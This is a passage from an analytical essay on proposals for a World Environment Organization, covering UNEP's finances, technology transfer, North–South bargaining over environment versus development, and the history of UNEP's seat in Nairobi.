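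The Global Environment Facility (2026) says it has provided more than $27 billion in financing over three decades, mostly in grants. By October 2026, donors had pledged the facility close to $4.4 billion for July 2026 to June 2030, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*, a report from the UN biodiversity conference. That is about 17% less than the $5.33 billion pledged for the previous four years, before adjusting for inflation.

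Climate finance has grown considerably, but the evidence on whether it adds to existing aid is poor. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first did so in 2022. Most of the public money was loans, and donors generally also reported it as development aid, which makes it hard to show that the money was additional. Developing countries received an estimated $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion in international public finance for adapting to climate change in 2024, according to Anews' *World not ready to adapt to worsening climate impacts* (2026). UNEP estimates that they will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. Tripling this finance, as governments have said they hope to do, would cover between 20% and 29% of that need.

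Chee and Khor complained correctly in 2001 that aid had fallen since Rio. Donors' aid had dropped from about 0.33% of their combined national income in 1992 to about 0.22%. It later recovered, so donors broke their promise by failing to increase aid, not by permanently reducing it.

### Technology and patents

Technology transfer means giving developing countries access to technology, and the skill to use it, on better terms than the market offers. Governments promised it at Rio and in many treaties. Nine years after Rio, Chee and Khor wrote that the promise "essentially remains on paper". They argued that governments have little technology to hand over because private companies own most of it. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, had also obliged developing countries to adopt stronger patent laws, which in their view put many clean products out of reach. They added that some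 of the technology that did arrive was obsolete or hazardous, so poor countries needed the expertise to assess technology before accepting it.

Whalley and Zissimos, who were much more supportive of a WEO, described the problem similarly. They noted that governments can hardly force companies to share their property, that the South is often a market for older equipment, and that the necessary skills rarely come with the machines.

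The best-known case supporting the patent argument comes from the ozone treaty. Indian chemical producers wanted to make HFC-134a, the main substitute for one of the banned coolants. They reported that a foreign owner of the technology had asked for $25 million, which they saw as a refusal to sell. The Multilateral Fund can pay for licences, but that does not help if the owner does not want to create a competitor.

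The evidence that patents block access to technology is weaker for energy. In 2007 the American legal scholar John Barton found that patents were seldom a severe barrier in solar power, wind power and biofuels, because many firms sold competing products and much of the basic technology was old. He worried more that a few firms might hold broad patents on newer technologies. The solar industry has since developed much as he expected. China now makes more than four fifths of the world's solar panels. Its firms bought production equipment on the open market and hired engineers who had trained abroad, with little help from any treaty, and they lowered prices worldwide.

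WTO members have extended the least developed countries' exemption from protecting patents under TRIPS until 2034. These countries still lack clean technology, and expensive credit, weak electricity grids and a shortage of technicians are more likely causes than patents. Chee and Khor's point about skills therefore applies better to them than their point about patents.

Their charge that the North broke its promise has also held up fairly well. They wanted an intergovernmental body that would work towards a general agreement on transferring clean technology. In 2010 the members of the climate convention created a committee and a centre for this purpose, but these mainly provide advice and small projects. Most clean technology has reached the South through trade and investment, on commercial terms. A WEO could train people and help them choose equipment, but it would need money to buy licences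 for patented technology.

### A broker for environmental bargains

Whalley and Zissimos proposed a WEO that would meet the demand for money directly. They thought governments had spent too much time writing principles and too little arranging payments. Many forests, reefs and rare species are in poor countries, while people in rich countries would pay something to preserve them. The two economists built on Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if it is clear who holds which rights, the parties to an environmental problem can often bargain their way to a better outcome.

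The proposed World Environment Organization (WEO) would have a council with a seat for every member and a staff that looked for possible deals. It would have no general rules about what a deal must contain and could not conclude deals for its members. Compensation could be cash or another benefit, such as better market access for a country's textiles.

An invented example shows when such a deal works. Country Y can earn $100 million by clearing a forest. The people of country X would pay up to $150 million to keep it standing. Negotiating the deal and monitoring the forest cost $10 million, which X pays. Both countries gain if Y receives more than $100 million and less than $140 million. At a price of $120 million each is $20 million better off. In general there is room for a bargain if

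value to X > Y's lost income + cost of the deal

If X valued the forest at only $105 million, the cost of the deal would exceed the possible gain and the loggers would go ahead.

The price within that range depends on bargaining strength. If several countries have similar forests, X can play them off against each other and push the price down towards $100 million. If they negotiate together, they may get nearly $140 million. Whalley and Zissimos expected joint bargaining to bring the South much larger transfers and thought a WEO would be a natural place for such bargaining.

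They also explained why such bargains are rare. Suppose the $150 million is spread over five rich countries that each value the forest at $30 million. Four of them could fund the deal, since together they would pay up to $120 million, and the fifth would benefit from the forest without paying. Each country would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay, but if two hold out, the other three can offer at most $90 million, and the deal fails even though all five wanted it. A WEO could bring all of them into one negotiating round and combine several deals, so that a country that stayed out of one might lose something in another.

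Timing is another obstacle. If X pays at once, Y can take the money and later demand more. If X pays after 20 years, Y has no assurance that a future government will honour the promise. Whalley and Zissimos wanted the WEO to hold the money in escrow, check the forest, and then either pay Y or refund X. The account would have to earn interest for Y, because at 5% interest, $120 million paid in 20 years is worth only about $45 million today.

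Escrow cannot solve every problem. Y's government may be unable to keep poor farmers out of the forest, or unwilling to use force against them. The parties may also disagree about ownership, since some people in the North treat tropical forests as belonging to all humanity, whereas the governments of forest countries insist that the forests are theirs. Whalley and Zissimos would accept in practice that whoever has custody of a forest may sell its protection, which largely concedes the Southern claim. They recognized that developing countries might still hesitate, because bargaining could look like giving up their right to compensation.

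Later experience supports the diagnosis of the problem more than the proposed solution. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half the income it expected from the oil. A UN-run trust fund was ready to hold the money in escrow, but too few countries wanted to pay. By 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, and Ecuador gave up the plan.

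Norway has paid Brazil large sums for reducing deforestation under a 2008 agreement, without any World Environment Organization. Indonesia withdrew from a similar agreement with Norway in 2021, complaining that Norway had not paid it for reductions already achieved. An impartial body that checked results and held the money might have saved that agreement, which suggests a useful but modest role for a broker.

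### Would a new organization bring new money?

Opponents of a WEO can reply that an organization has only the money its members give it. Parliaments decide how much to spend on the environment abroad, and renaming UNEP gives them no reason to spend more. Chee and Khor came close to this view when they wrote that "substance and goals should precede form". They thought the urgent task was to obtain the money and technology already promised, and that a debate about organizations could distract from it.

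Whalley and Zissimos propose a partial solution that does not assume donors will become more generous. They think some money stays unspent because donors do not trust recipients to deliver or each other to contribute, and that a trusted broker could release it. Ecuador's failed attempt to raise money for leaving the oil under Yasuní National Park in the ground suggests that less of this money is available than they hoped, although donors may be more willing to pay to protect a forest.

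Developing countries can also secure money by refusing to cooperate without it, as they did with the ozone fund. Rich countries agreed to pay because continued production of ozone-depleting chemicals in China and India would have undone their own efforts. Developing countries have the same leverage over the climate, where their emissions matter, but very little when they need money for their own cities' water supply. A WEO would not change that, except perhaps by helping them negotiate together. The objection is therefore sound against proposals that offer a new legal form without a funding plan, but weaker against designs that link Southern duties to Northern payments, as the ozone treaty did.

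### UNEP's money now

UNEP's present finances show what a successor would inherit. Voluntary contributions supply about 95% of its income, according to UNEP, and the UN's regular budget about 5%. The Environment Fund is the main source of money that UNEP can use as its programme requires. For most of the rest, donors decide in advance what the money is for. UNEP's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions* (2025) compares its two-year budgets with its spending, in millions of dollars:

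| Source | Budget 2024–25 | Projected spending 2024–25 | Budget 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment Fund | 200 | 177 | 200 |
| UN regular budget | 46 | 41 | 42 |
| Earmarked funds | 322 | 622 | 448 |
| Programme support costs | 32 | 58 | 45 |
| GEF and Green Climate Fund | 272 | 500 | 378 |
| Total | 872 | 1,397 | 1,113 |

UNEP's 2026–27 budget is 28% higher than its 2024–25 budget, but about 20% lower than what it expected to spend in 2024–25. UNEP had carried the 2024–25 budget over from the pandemic years, and donors then gave far more earmarked money than it had planned for. The Environment Fund, however, stayed below its target. It accounts for only about an eighth of the projected spending, so donors largely determine what UNEP does by choosing which projects to fund.

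The Environment Fund received a record $90 million in both 2023 and 2024, against an annual budget of $100 million. In October 2025, UNEP expected at most about $80 million for that year and a further 10% fall in 2026, because some of the largest donors were cutting their payments. Even the record is below the original 1972 goal after adjusting for inflation. That goal was $100 million over five years, or $20 million a year, which is roughly $140 million a year at 2024 prices.

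Fifteen industrialized countries provide more than 90% of the Environment Fund's income, according to UNEP's *Environment Fund*. In 2024 Norway, the Netherlands and Germany gave the most. UNEP suggests a share for each member according to its circumstances, but payment is voluntary. UNEP reports that the number of members paying their full share rose from 59 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Many of these must be developing countries, since there are not 77 industrialized ones. Their shares are too small to make up for a large donor's cut.

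*DEVELOPED COUNTRIES URGED TO LEAD FUNDING OF UNEP* (Chatterjee, 2025) reports how governments argued over UNEP's funding in Nairobi in September 2025. Kenya, speaking for the G77 and China, wanted developed countries to take the lead, especially in paying into the Environment Fund and giving money without conditions on its use. Indonesia invoked common but differentiated responsibilities and pointed out that core and other flexible funding made up only about 16% of UNEP's income, against a UN target of 30%. Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, encouraged all members to honour their contributions and, where possible, raise them.

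The European Union wanted more donors, including companies, foundations and development banks, but said their money should supplement, not replace, governments' contributions. Canada worried about the dependence on fifteen countries. Germany encouraged every member that could afford it to contribute. Chile doubted that the search for other sources would achieve much. It noted that companies supplied $1.1 million, almost nothing, and that the GEF and the Green Climate Fund draw on the same governments.

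The G77 and the Europeans disagreed less than the old slogans suggest. The G77 accepted that UNEP needed more varied sources of money, and the Europeans did not dispute that governments should keep paying. They disagreed about who should make up for traditional donors' shrinking contributions. This question matters most for China and other countries that negotiate with the South but can now afford to give more. In the budget of the UN climate secretariat, where an agreed scale sets contributions, China's share rose from 15% to 20% for 2026–27, according to Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks*.

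In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, adopted a $1.1 billion budget after "sometimes fraught negotiations", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Dialogue Earth's *How the Global South tried to steer the recent UN Environment Assembly* reports that the United States, the sixth-largest contributor to the Environment Fund in 2024, stepped back from the talks on all decisions but remained a member of UNEP. In May 2026 UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, wrote that its budget had tightened and staff had left while governments were asking more of it, according to Radio Generation's *UNEP warns funding and staffing pressures threaten global environmental cooperation*.

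If UNEP became a specialized agency, it would receive assessed contributions from its members and depend less on individual donors. Chee and Khor wanted UNEP to keep its existing status but receive assessed contributions for its administration, with the developed countries paying for its operations. But governments can pay their assessed contributions late or not at all. The small part of UNEP's income that already comes from assessed contributions, through the UN's regular budget, faces a 15% cut for 2026, and UNEP can spend even the reduced sum only if the UN has the cash.

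## Environment or sustainable development

A WEO with a secure budget could still spend it on things developing countries consider secondary. Governments have therefore argued for decades over whether such a body should work for "the environment" or for "sustainable development". In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development defined sustainable development as meeting today's needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. The choice affects who attends meetings, how members judge the organization's results and what it may pay for.

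### The Founex report

In June 1971 Maurice Strong, the Canadian who organized the Stockholm conference, brought 27 experts to Founex, a village near Geneva. Many people in developing countries doubted that the environment had much to do with their urgent needs, and Strong wanted the panel to work out how the two were related.

The panel's membership was more mixed than Najam's description of it as a group of Southern intellectuals suggests. About half the members worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Japan, according to the list in the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971). Gamani Corea of the central bank of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) chaired the panel, and the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, then at the World Bank, was its rapporteur. The other members included Samir Amin, an Egyptian Marxist who ran an institute in Dakar, and Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch winner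 of the first Nobel prize in economics. Most were economists or planners rather than ecologists. Regional seminars in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Beirut later strongly endorsed the panel's report, and Southern governments made it the basis of their position at Stockholm.

The panel distinguished between environmental problems caused by poverty and those caused by growth. Poverty led to foul water, bad housing, hunger and disease, which threatened "life itself" and not only its quality. Growth brought pesticides, factory waste and silted reservoirs. In most developing countries the problems of poverty did far more harm, and the panel concluded that development was "essentially a cure" for them. It accepted that development caused environmental problems in industrialized countries.

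The report also warned that badly planned development could do the same damage in poor countries, and that rapid growth in many of them had come with rising unemployment and inequality. Later users of the report tended to leave this warning out. The panel wanted governments to plan for these effects, but insisted that each country decide for itself how much growth to give up. The United Nations paper that accompanied the report recommended that governments tie their environmental offices closely to their development planning offices. Southern governments later asked for much the same thing at the international level.

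Later evidence supports the Founex panel's claim that development cures the environmental problems it put first. The World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1992 compared countries at different income levels. Access to clean water and sanitation improved steadily as incomes rose. Soot and sulphur in city air got worse at first and then better, while carbon dioxide and household waste per person kept rising. The panel's argument therefore fails for climate change, which became the main subject of environmental diplomacy twenty years after Founex.

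### What Indira Gandhi said in Stockholm

Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, was the only head of government at the conference apart from her Swedish host. She asked, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" People usually misquote this as a statement that poverty is the worst form of pollution, and many have taken it to mean that poor countries should grow first and clean up later.

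Just before it, however, she had said, "We do not wish to impoverish the environment any further", and added that India could not forget its poor. She argued that nobody could stop people who lived in and around forests from poaching and stripping the vegetation unless they had work and could buy what they needed. In her view conservation and development were compatible, and the real conflict was with the reckless exploitation of both people and land. She was making a case for protecting nature by reducing poverty, and her government acted on the protection of nature. India passed a wildlife protection law later in 1972 and began Project Tiger, a national programme of tiger reserves, in 1973.

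Other delegations were blunter. Ivory Coast announced that it would prefer more pollution problems in so far as they were evidence of industrialization.

### How the South came to take part

Najam divides the thirty years from the Stockholm conference to the Johannesburg summit of 2002 into three periods. At Stockholm, the developing countries contested the agenda itself. They got more attention than they expected, partly because most of the Soviet bloc boycotted the conference, which kept Cold War quarrels out of it. By the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio they were taking part, though reluctantly, and by Johannesburg they were pressing for results.

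The idea of sustainable development made much of this change possible. Developing countries were sceptical when the World Commission popularized it in 1987, but warmed to it as they prepared for Rio and saw that it could put their priorities on the agenda. In 1989, after heated debate, the General Assembly adopted the resolution convening the Rio conference. The resolution called economic growth in developing countries essential for dealing with environmental degradation, affirmed each state's right to exploit its own resources, and listed poor countries' debts among the problems to address.

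The names of the conferences show how far the language changed. Stockholm was about the "Human Environment", Rio about "Environment and Development", and Johannesburg was the "World Summit on Sustainable Development". Najam considers the "and" in Rio's title perhaps the South's greatest achievement there. He adds that he is describing a change in how governments talk, and that action has been much slower. He cites a survey of more than 250 environmentally informed people in 71 countries, in which respondents from developing countries remembered Rio very favourably but called its implementation a dismal failure.

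The second part of his explanation for the South's growing cooperation is harder to reconcile with the account of a Southern success. Northern universities, environmental groups and training programmes educated a generation of Southern officials and experts, whose careers came to depend on international environmental policy. The South may therefore have become more cooperative partly because its negotiators had changed, and not only because the North had made concessions.

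### The objection to an organization for the environment alone

Chee and Khor stated the objection most fully in 2001. At Rio, governments had agreed to treat environment and development together, and a UN summit in 1995 had added social development, giving sustainable development economic, social and environmental aims. If governments strengthened only UNEP, the environmental aim would gain staff, money and political attention that the others lacked. The UN would then tend to neglect the economic and social aims or, worse, give less weight to development and fairness when it dealt with environmental problems. Chee and Khor still considered the environment important, and wrote that the South would suffer most from its decline.

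The argument depends on the three aims starting with roughly equal support. This is hard to defend on size alone, because the World Bank Group committed more than $100 billion in its 2024 financial year, while UNEP spends about $700 million a year. A stronger environmental body could therefore be seen as correcting an imbalance. Chee and Khor, who distrusted the World Bank and the IMF, would answer that these lenders do not represent development as the South understands it.

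The objection is stronger when it concerns rules. Environmental treaties can require a government to limit what its industries do, but most promises of aid and technology made at Rio were not binding. A WEO that was good at producing new treaties could widen that gap even if its budget stayed small.

### What the wording changes in practice

The environment ministers who attend an environmental body's meetings can approve a plan to protect forests, but in most governments other ministers control taxes, trade and public investment. Chee and Khor wanted environment ministers to take such plans to a forum on sustainable development, where ministers of finance and development could commit to carrying them out.

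The wording also affects what counts as success. Najam found that most Northern scholars judged environmental institutions by their ecological results, while developing countries at Johannesburg asked about aid, trade barriers and poverty. The same difference produced a nearly permanent argument in UNEP's council, where developing countries wanted UNEP to do more for sustainable development and industrialized countries, led by the United States, wanted it to keep strictly to the environment.

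In India, the authorities moved villages out of several tiger reserves to make room for wildlife. An environmental organization could judge the programme by the number of tigers, but one for sustainable development would also have to find out how the villagers lived afterwards.

Funding rules have the most direct effect. Chee and Khor objected to the global-benefits rule of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) because in many projects nobody can separate global benefits from local ones. Terraces on a hillside, for example, keep a farmer's soil in place and also store carbon. Chee and Khor wanted the GEF to also support projects with purely local benefits and to pay for the development components of projects.

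Cullet (2010), in *Environment and Development*, gives the example of land degradation, a critical problem for many of the poorest countries. Developing countries obtained a treaty on desertification in return for joining the climate and biodiversity talks. Governments adopted it in 1994, but the GEF, the main environmental fund, did not make land degradation one of its funding areas until 2002. A mandate can matter this much wherever it determines what an organization may fund, which is one reason to watch the choice between "AI for development" and "AI safety".

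### A World Environment and Development Organization

Biermann and Simonis expected most developing countries to reject a purely environmental organization, so they proposed a World Environment and Development Organization. It would replace UNEP, the GEF and the Commission on Sustainable Development, and absorb the larger treaty secretariats.

They did not want the organization to promote development as such, but its policies would have to avoid endangering economic growth and poverty reduction in the South, and it would have to share burdens fairly. It would adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and compensate developing countries for the extra costs of global environmental policy.

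In January 1999 the environment spokeswoman of the German Social Democrats, then in government, called for merging UNEP and the Commission with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs development projects in poor countries. Biermann and Simonis advised against including UNDP because it was much larger than UNEP and they feared that its project work would hamper the new body's efforts to stimulate policy and cooperation. Industrialized countries had long opposed a stronger UN organization for development, although some might welcome a merger that saved money. James Gustave Speth, a former head of UNDP, supported a world environment organization but did not want UNDP to become part of it.

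The proposal addresses a government's fear that new environmental rules will hold back its growth, provided that the founding treaty gives the limit legal force, since a word in the title would not be enough. It does much less to address the concerns of Chee and Khor, who wanted governments to strengthen the economic and social side of the UN at the same time, because it would strengthen no body on that side and would dissolve the Commission they were relying on.

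### The Commission on Sustainable Development

The UN created the Commission after the Rio conference to follow up Agenda 21, the conference's plan of action. It had 53 member governments and reported to the Economic and Social Council. Developing countries supported it, according to Najam, because its mandate included development.

By 2001 even supporters of the Commission on Sustainable Development were disappointed. Chee and Khor valued its open debates, in which private groups could take part, but found no progress on money and technology. The Commission met once a year, returned to each subject only after several years, and had too few staff to follow up its decisions, which were not binding. Its wider mandate allowed the ministers it needed from finance, the economy and foreign affairs to attend, but gave them no reason to. Biermann and Simonis noted that ministers for the environment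 and development took part but these ministers did not.

Chee and Khor proposed giving the Commission more staff and a smaller representative group that would meet throughout the year. They also wanted it to review the policies of the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO at its annual sessions. These reviews would have made the Commission a real counterpart to a stronger UNEP, but they would have needed the consent of the governments that controlled those organizations, and those governments had little reason to agree.

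The Commission never acquired such powers. Its members failed to agree on a final text in 2007 and again in 2011. Governments at the 2012 Rio conference decided to replace it with a High-level Political Forum, and it met for the last time in 2013. The new forum has more prestige because it brings heads of government together every four years, but it cannot make binding decisions either. Judging by this record, the demand to strengthen both sides together was a weak plan, though reasonable in principle.

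### Does a mandate for everything direct anything?

Cullet doubts that the term "sustainable development" gives an organization much guidance, because UNEP, the WTO, the World Bank and protest movements can all endorse it while defining it differently. His example is the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme that let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for emission cuts in poor ones. Depending on the definition, one can call the scheme sustainable because it helps to limit climate change, or object that it uses up the cheapest cuts, so that poor countries will face higher costs when they have to reduce their own emissions.

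Vagueness has not clearly helped the South either. Cullet observes that environmental law was broadened because of poverty in developing countries, yet the needs of poor people there never became its main concern. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 are similarly broad, covering 17 subjects from hunger to oceans. In 2022, Frank Biermann and other researchers reviewed more than 3,000 studies of them and found that the goals had changed how governments talked much more than what they legislated or spent.

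But a broad aim can work if it comes with precise rules. The ozone treaty's fund and its later deadlines for developing countries protect their development without mentioning every part of it. This suggests that Southern governments would get more from specific clauses on funding and deadlines than from the usual demand for a wider mandate.

### Development as cover for governments

Maria Ivanova, the historian of UNEP's founding, argues that some governments of the 1970s used the language of development to protect their own power. Brazil, which was under military rule from 1964 to 1985, fits this description well. It led the resistance to strong international rules at Stockholm and opposed a draft principle that would have required states to inform their neighbours about projects that might harm them. Brazil was then planning the huge Itaipu dam upstream of Argentina and did not want to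 give Argentina a say. The conference left the principle out of its declaration.

Brazil's economy grew by about 10% a year in the late 1960s and early 1970s, while the gap between rich and poor widened. The Founex panel, whose members included the Brazilian diplomat Miguel Ozorio de Almeida, warned against this pattern of development.

But a self-interested government can still have a sound argument. India was a democracy when Gandhi spoke in Stockholm, although she suspended civil liberties three years later. Brazil kept pressing for the link between environment and development after its generals had left office, and hosted the conference that formally recognized it. Chee and Khor, who had no government to protect, made the same case in 2001. Ivanova's criticism is most useful as a reason to ask whether poor people gain from each project that a government defends as development.

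## Why UNEP is in Nairobi and why the seat matters

The Stockholm conference left the General Assembly to decide where to put the new environment secretariat. Developing countries got the assembly to choose Nairobi, against the wishes of several rich governments. Since then, many developing countries have checked every plan to replace UNEP for signs that it would move the headquarters out of Nairobi.

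### The decision of 1972

Most participants expected UNEP to be based in Geneva, according to Maria Ivanova's account from the archives. The staff who had organized the Stockholm conference already worked there, and the UN assumed in its first cost estimates that they would stay. Kenya, which had earlier tried to attract the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) before it went to Vienna, campaigned hard for the new body. Cairo, Mexico City and New Delhi were also candidates, but they withdrew, which left the G77 with a single Southern city to support.

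The argument took place in the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic questions. On 3 November 1972 the Kenyan delegate, Joseph Odero-Jowi, introduced a draft resolution that would put the secretariat in a developing country but did not name a city. The minutes of the UN General Assembly (1972) record his replies to objections. Some delegates wanted a site near other UN bodies, for technical reasons. He replied that governments had always chosen sites on political grounds and should do so again. Others thought a small secretariat belonged in an existing UN office, and he said that developing countries would take it however small it was. He also recalled the arguments made in 1967, when UNIDO was set up, that the South lacked the facilities and the UN could not afford to build them. He thought a global organization had a duty to build them.

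Malta, a developing country, supported the resolution's aim but disliked its wording. It feared the text would write the division between rich and poor countries into the UN's formal decisions. It wanted to replace "equitable geographical distribution", a phrase governments used for elections to committees, with a milder reference to wider distribution. Malta had also offered a site, so it had an interest in the outcome.

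Three days later Egypt, speaking for the G77, moved to write "Nairobi, Kenya" into the draft. The United States objected. It preferred New York but would consider Geneva, arguing that a body meant mainly to coordinate other organizations should be close to them. It complained that a bloc had virtually settled the matter in advance, and asked for a secret ballot among all the sites offered. Britain said it might propose London to keep the other candidates under consideration.

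The United States also insisted on seeing the costs first. A UN finance official told the committee that he had detailed figures only for Geneva and that a full comparison would take six to eight weeks. Odero-Jowi could not see why, since the secretariat had known the possible sites since Stockholm. He pointed out that the committee had just approved a conference in Canada without any such figures. (The chairman answered that the conference would cost nothing in 1973.)

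Ivanova puts the eventual estimates at $2.3 million for Nairobi and $1.3 million for Geneva. The committee chose Nairobi anyway, by 93 votes to 1 with 30 abstentions.

The final vote was much less divided. According to the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Location of the environment secretariat* (1972), 128 of the 132 members voted in favour on 15 December and the other four did not vote. At least 27 of the 31 governments that had opposed the proposal or abstained in committee must therefore have changed their vote. The seat won more votes than the resolution that created UNEP, which passed the same day with 116, or a companion resolution on development and environment, which received 110. The Assembly did not record how each country voted, and the governments that switched may have seen no point in opposing the proposal after losing in committee.

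### A price, a way to sideline UNEP, or solidarity

One explanation is that the North accepted Nairobi in exchange for Southern consent to a new environmental body. Najam comes close to this view. In his account, the South changed its mind about UNEP once Kenya was to be the host, partly out of solidarity and partly because it hoped to turn the new body towards development.

The order of events is evidence against a strict bargain. The committee approved UNEP's council and fund before it discussed where to put the secretariat, so developing countries voted for both without knowing the location. They had also just won four more seats on the council, which grew from 54 members to 58. An informal understanding is still possible, because the Assembly took its final votes on everything together in December. But Najam's account explains the South's later attachment to UNEP better than it explains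 the choice of Nairobi.

Konrad von Moltke suggested that governments put UNEP in Nairobi to keep it on the margins. Some of them certainly wanted a weak body. British papers released thirty years later describe private meetings before the Stockholm conference at which Britain, the United States and several other Western governments planned to limit what the conference could do. But Britain and the United States also spoke most forcefully against Nairobi in the committee, when they could simply have kept quiet if they wanted distance to weaken UNEP. The abstentions and the unanimous final vote could mean that some rich countries did not mind the result, but they do not show that those countries planned it.

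Ivanova attributes Kenya's victory in an open vote to Southern solidarity, and the debate supports her. Tunisia would have preferred to postpone the decision, saw merit in Vienna, Geneva and New York, and worried about offending Mediterranean neighbours that had offered sites. But it promised to vote with the G77 if there was a vote. The American request for a secret ballot makes most sense if other governments had similar doubts, since secrecy would have let them vote against the G77 without being identified.

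Developing countries also had enough votes to win. The committee's records for the afternoon of 3 November list two votes on housing in poor countries, which the developing countries won by 81 to none with 34 abstentions and by 82 to 6 with 27 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1972). A British motion to send such questions to UNEP's future council failed by 76 votes to 18. Neither side was fully united, since Canada and the Netherlands voted against Britain while Malta and Laos voted with it, but a majority of that size could decide the seat without Northern consent. Solidarity does not explain why the seat went to Nairobi rather than New Delhi or Cairo. The explanation lies in the campaign and the withdrawals, which took place largely outside the committee room.

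### What governments want from a seat

Kenya's case for hosting UNEP rested mainly on fairness. The UN's main offices and its agencies were in North America and Western Europe, although most of its members were elsewhere. Liberia's delegate told the UN General Assembly that developing countries needed "some sense of belonging". Hosting UNEP gives a country no extra votes, so the argument is about recognition and access more than formal power. It is a good argument for spreading UN offices around the world, but it does not favour one Southern city over another.

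The 1972 estimates clearly favoured Geneva on cost. The extra $1 million for Nairobi was a twentieth of the Environment Fund's planned annual income. Part of the difference probably came from setting up a new office, and Kenya was right that such a comparison always favours cities that already have an office. A poor country could never catch up if the UN only built where it had built before. But the United States was also right that legislatures would ask what they were getting for their money, and UNEP depended on what they chose to give.

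The case for locating UNEP near other agencies rested on its coordinating role. The UN General Assembly created it as a small secretariat to serve as a focal point for environmental work across the UN system. Officials who coordinate others need to know them and hear early about their plans, and much of this happens through informal conversation. Even so, the WTO has distant relations with the ILO, its neighbour in Geneva, which suggests that agencies need a reason to cooperate as well as proximity.

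A seat also affects which governments can follow an organization's day-to-day work. Between the large meetings, ambassadors in Nairobi review UNEP's budget and prepare its decisions. Nearly every UN member has a mission in New York, and most have one in Geneva, where they also deal with trade, health and human rights. Nairobi suits the many African countries that already have embassies in Kenya. Most small island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean have no embassy there, although environmental decisions matter greatly to them. They have to send someone from far away, rely on the G77 or go unrepresented. Southern countries' interests therefore differ on the seat, and Nairobi is fairer to Africa than to the South as a whole.

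Finally, hosts want the jobs and the prestige. Liberia said openly that the secretariat would bring economic benefits to Africa. International staff rent houses and send their children to local schools, the organization hires local people, and delegates fill hotels. Rich hosts value these things too, which is why so many European cities competed for a secretariat that everyone expected to be small.

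### Has Nairobi held UNEP back?

Ivanova attributes UNEP's difficulty in coordinating other UN bodies partly to its distance from them. In the 1970s and 1980s, calls from Nairobi were expensive and unreliable, and meeting another agency usually meant flying to Europe or New York. UNEP also had trouble persuading some specialists to move to Nairobi. It opened offices closer to its partners, including one in Paris that works with industry. These offices helped with contacts but spread a small staff more thinly.

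Governments dispersed environmental institutions further by putting the secretariats of new treaties in other cities. The climate and desertification secretariats are in Bonn, the biodiversity secretariat is in Montreal, and the hazardous waste secretariat is in Geneva. UNEP would have had to work with secretariats in several cities even if its own headquarters had been in Geneva.

Being in Nairobi probably made UNEP's coordinating job harder, especially before email, but it does not explain most of UNEP's weakness. A headquarters in Europe would not have given UNEP more unrestricted money or authority over other agencies. The successful ozone treaty has had its secretariat in Nairobi throughout, so its rules and its fund evidently mattered more than the secretariat's location. It is still hard to say how much better UNEP would have done in Europe.

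Najam also reports the view that the seat benefited developing countries by giving them influence over UNEP, and that it helped draw them into environmental diplomacy after their resistance at Stockholm. This is plausible, particularly for African governments, whose diplomats could take part at little cost. But the seat's effect is hard to separate from other changes between 1972 and 1992, including the arrival of sustainable development as a common language.

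### The fear of a move to Europe

The 1972 resolution fixes UNEP's seat as a UN programme. If UNEP became a specialized agency, the governments negotiating its founding treaty would have to settle the seat again, so even a plan that never mentioned Nairobi could put the city's status as host at risk. A World Environment Organization that absorbed the treaty secretariats would also have most of its new staff in Bonn, Geneva and Montreal, and its members might ask why they should run it from Kenya.

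The identity of the sponsors added to the suspicion. France and Germany were among the leading advocates of an upgrade, and both already hosted international environmental offices. Most specialized agencies have their headquarters in Europe. African officials had reason to expect that European governments would offer buildings and money, as they had in 1972, if the location of the seat were reopened.

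However, UNIDO kept its seat in Vienna when it became a specialized agency. An organization can change its legal form without moving, and its founding treaty can name the city. The later European plans for a UNEO promised to keep it in Nairobi, and African governments came to support a specialized agency on that condition. In 2012 governments at Rio also agreed to bring UNEP's headquarters functions together in Nairobi. The possible loss of the Nairobi seat is the Southern objection to a WEO that is easiest to meet with a single clause. The clause would have to cover the senior staff and the main meetings as well as the official address, because an organization can keep its headquarters in one city while its important work moves to another.

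### UN posts move to Nairobi

In 1972 the United States used the budget as an argument against Nairobi, but by 2026 the UN was using it as an argument for moving staff there. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched UN80, a reform meant to help the UN operate with less money. *Nature and the Environment* (2026), an Inter Press Service opinion article, puts the target at a spending cut of roughly 20% and reports that the UN has decided to shift staff from expensive cities such as New York and Geneva to cheaper ones such as Bonn and Nairobi.

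Kenya's government welcomed the change. It said in 2025 that UNICEF, UN Women and the UN Population Fund would move large parts of their headquarters work to Nairobi by the end of 2026. Guterres also proposed a single payroll team divided between New York, Nairobi and Entebbe in Uganda. The General Assembly had already approved more than $300 million for new offices and conference rooms at the Nairobi complex, half a century after Odero-Jowi demanded that the UN create facilities where they were missing.

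In Geneva, by contrast, UN staff demonstrated against the cuts in May 2025, and in July their union passed a motion of no confidence in Guterres and his reform. The Swiss government put together a package of about 270 million francs to support Geneva as a host city.

For most of the staff affected, UN80 means losing a job rather than moving to Kenya. Guterres's proposal for the 2026 budget alone would have abolished 2,681 posts. Nairobi gains posts because it is cheap, as does Bonn, and not because the purpose is to give the South its share. Nairobi could therefore lose those posts if it became expensive.

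The transfers weaken the old complaint that UNEP is far from its partners, because more of those partners will have staff nearby. They do less to achieve the fairness that Kenya demanded in 1972, when Odero-Jowi spoke of taking part in policy-making. The governing boards of UNICEF, UN Women and the Population Fund still meet in New York.

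## Votes and voice in a stronger organization

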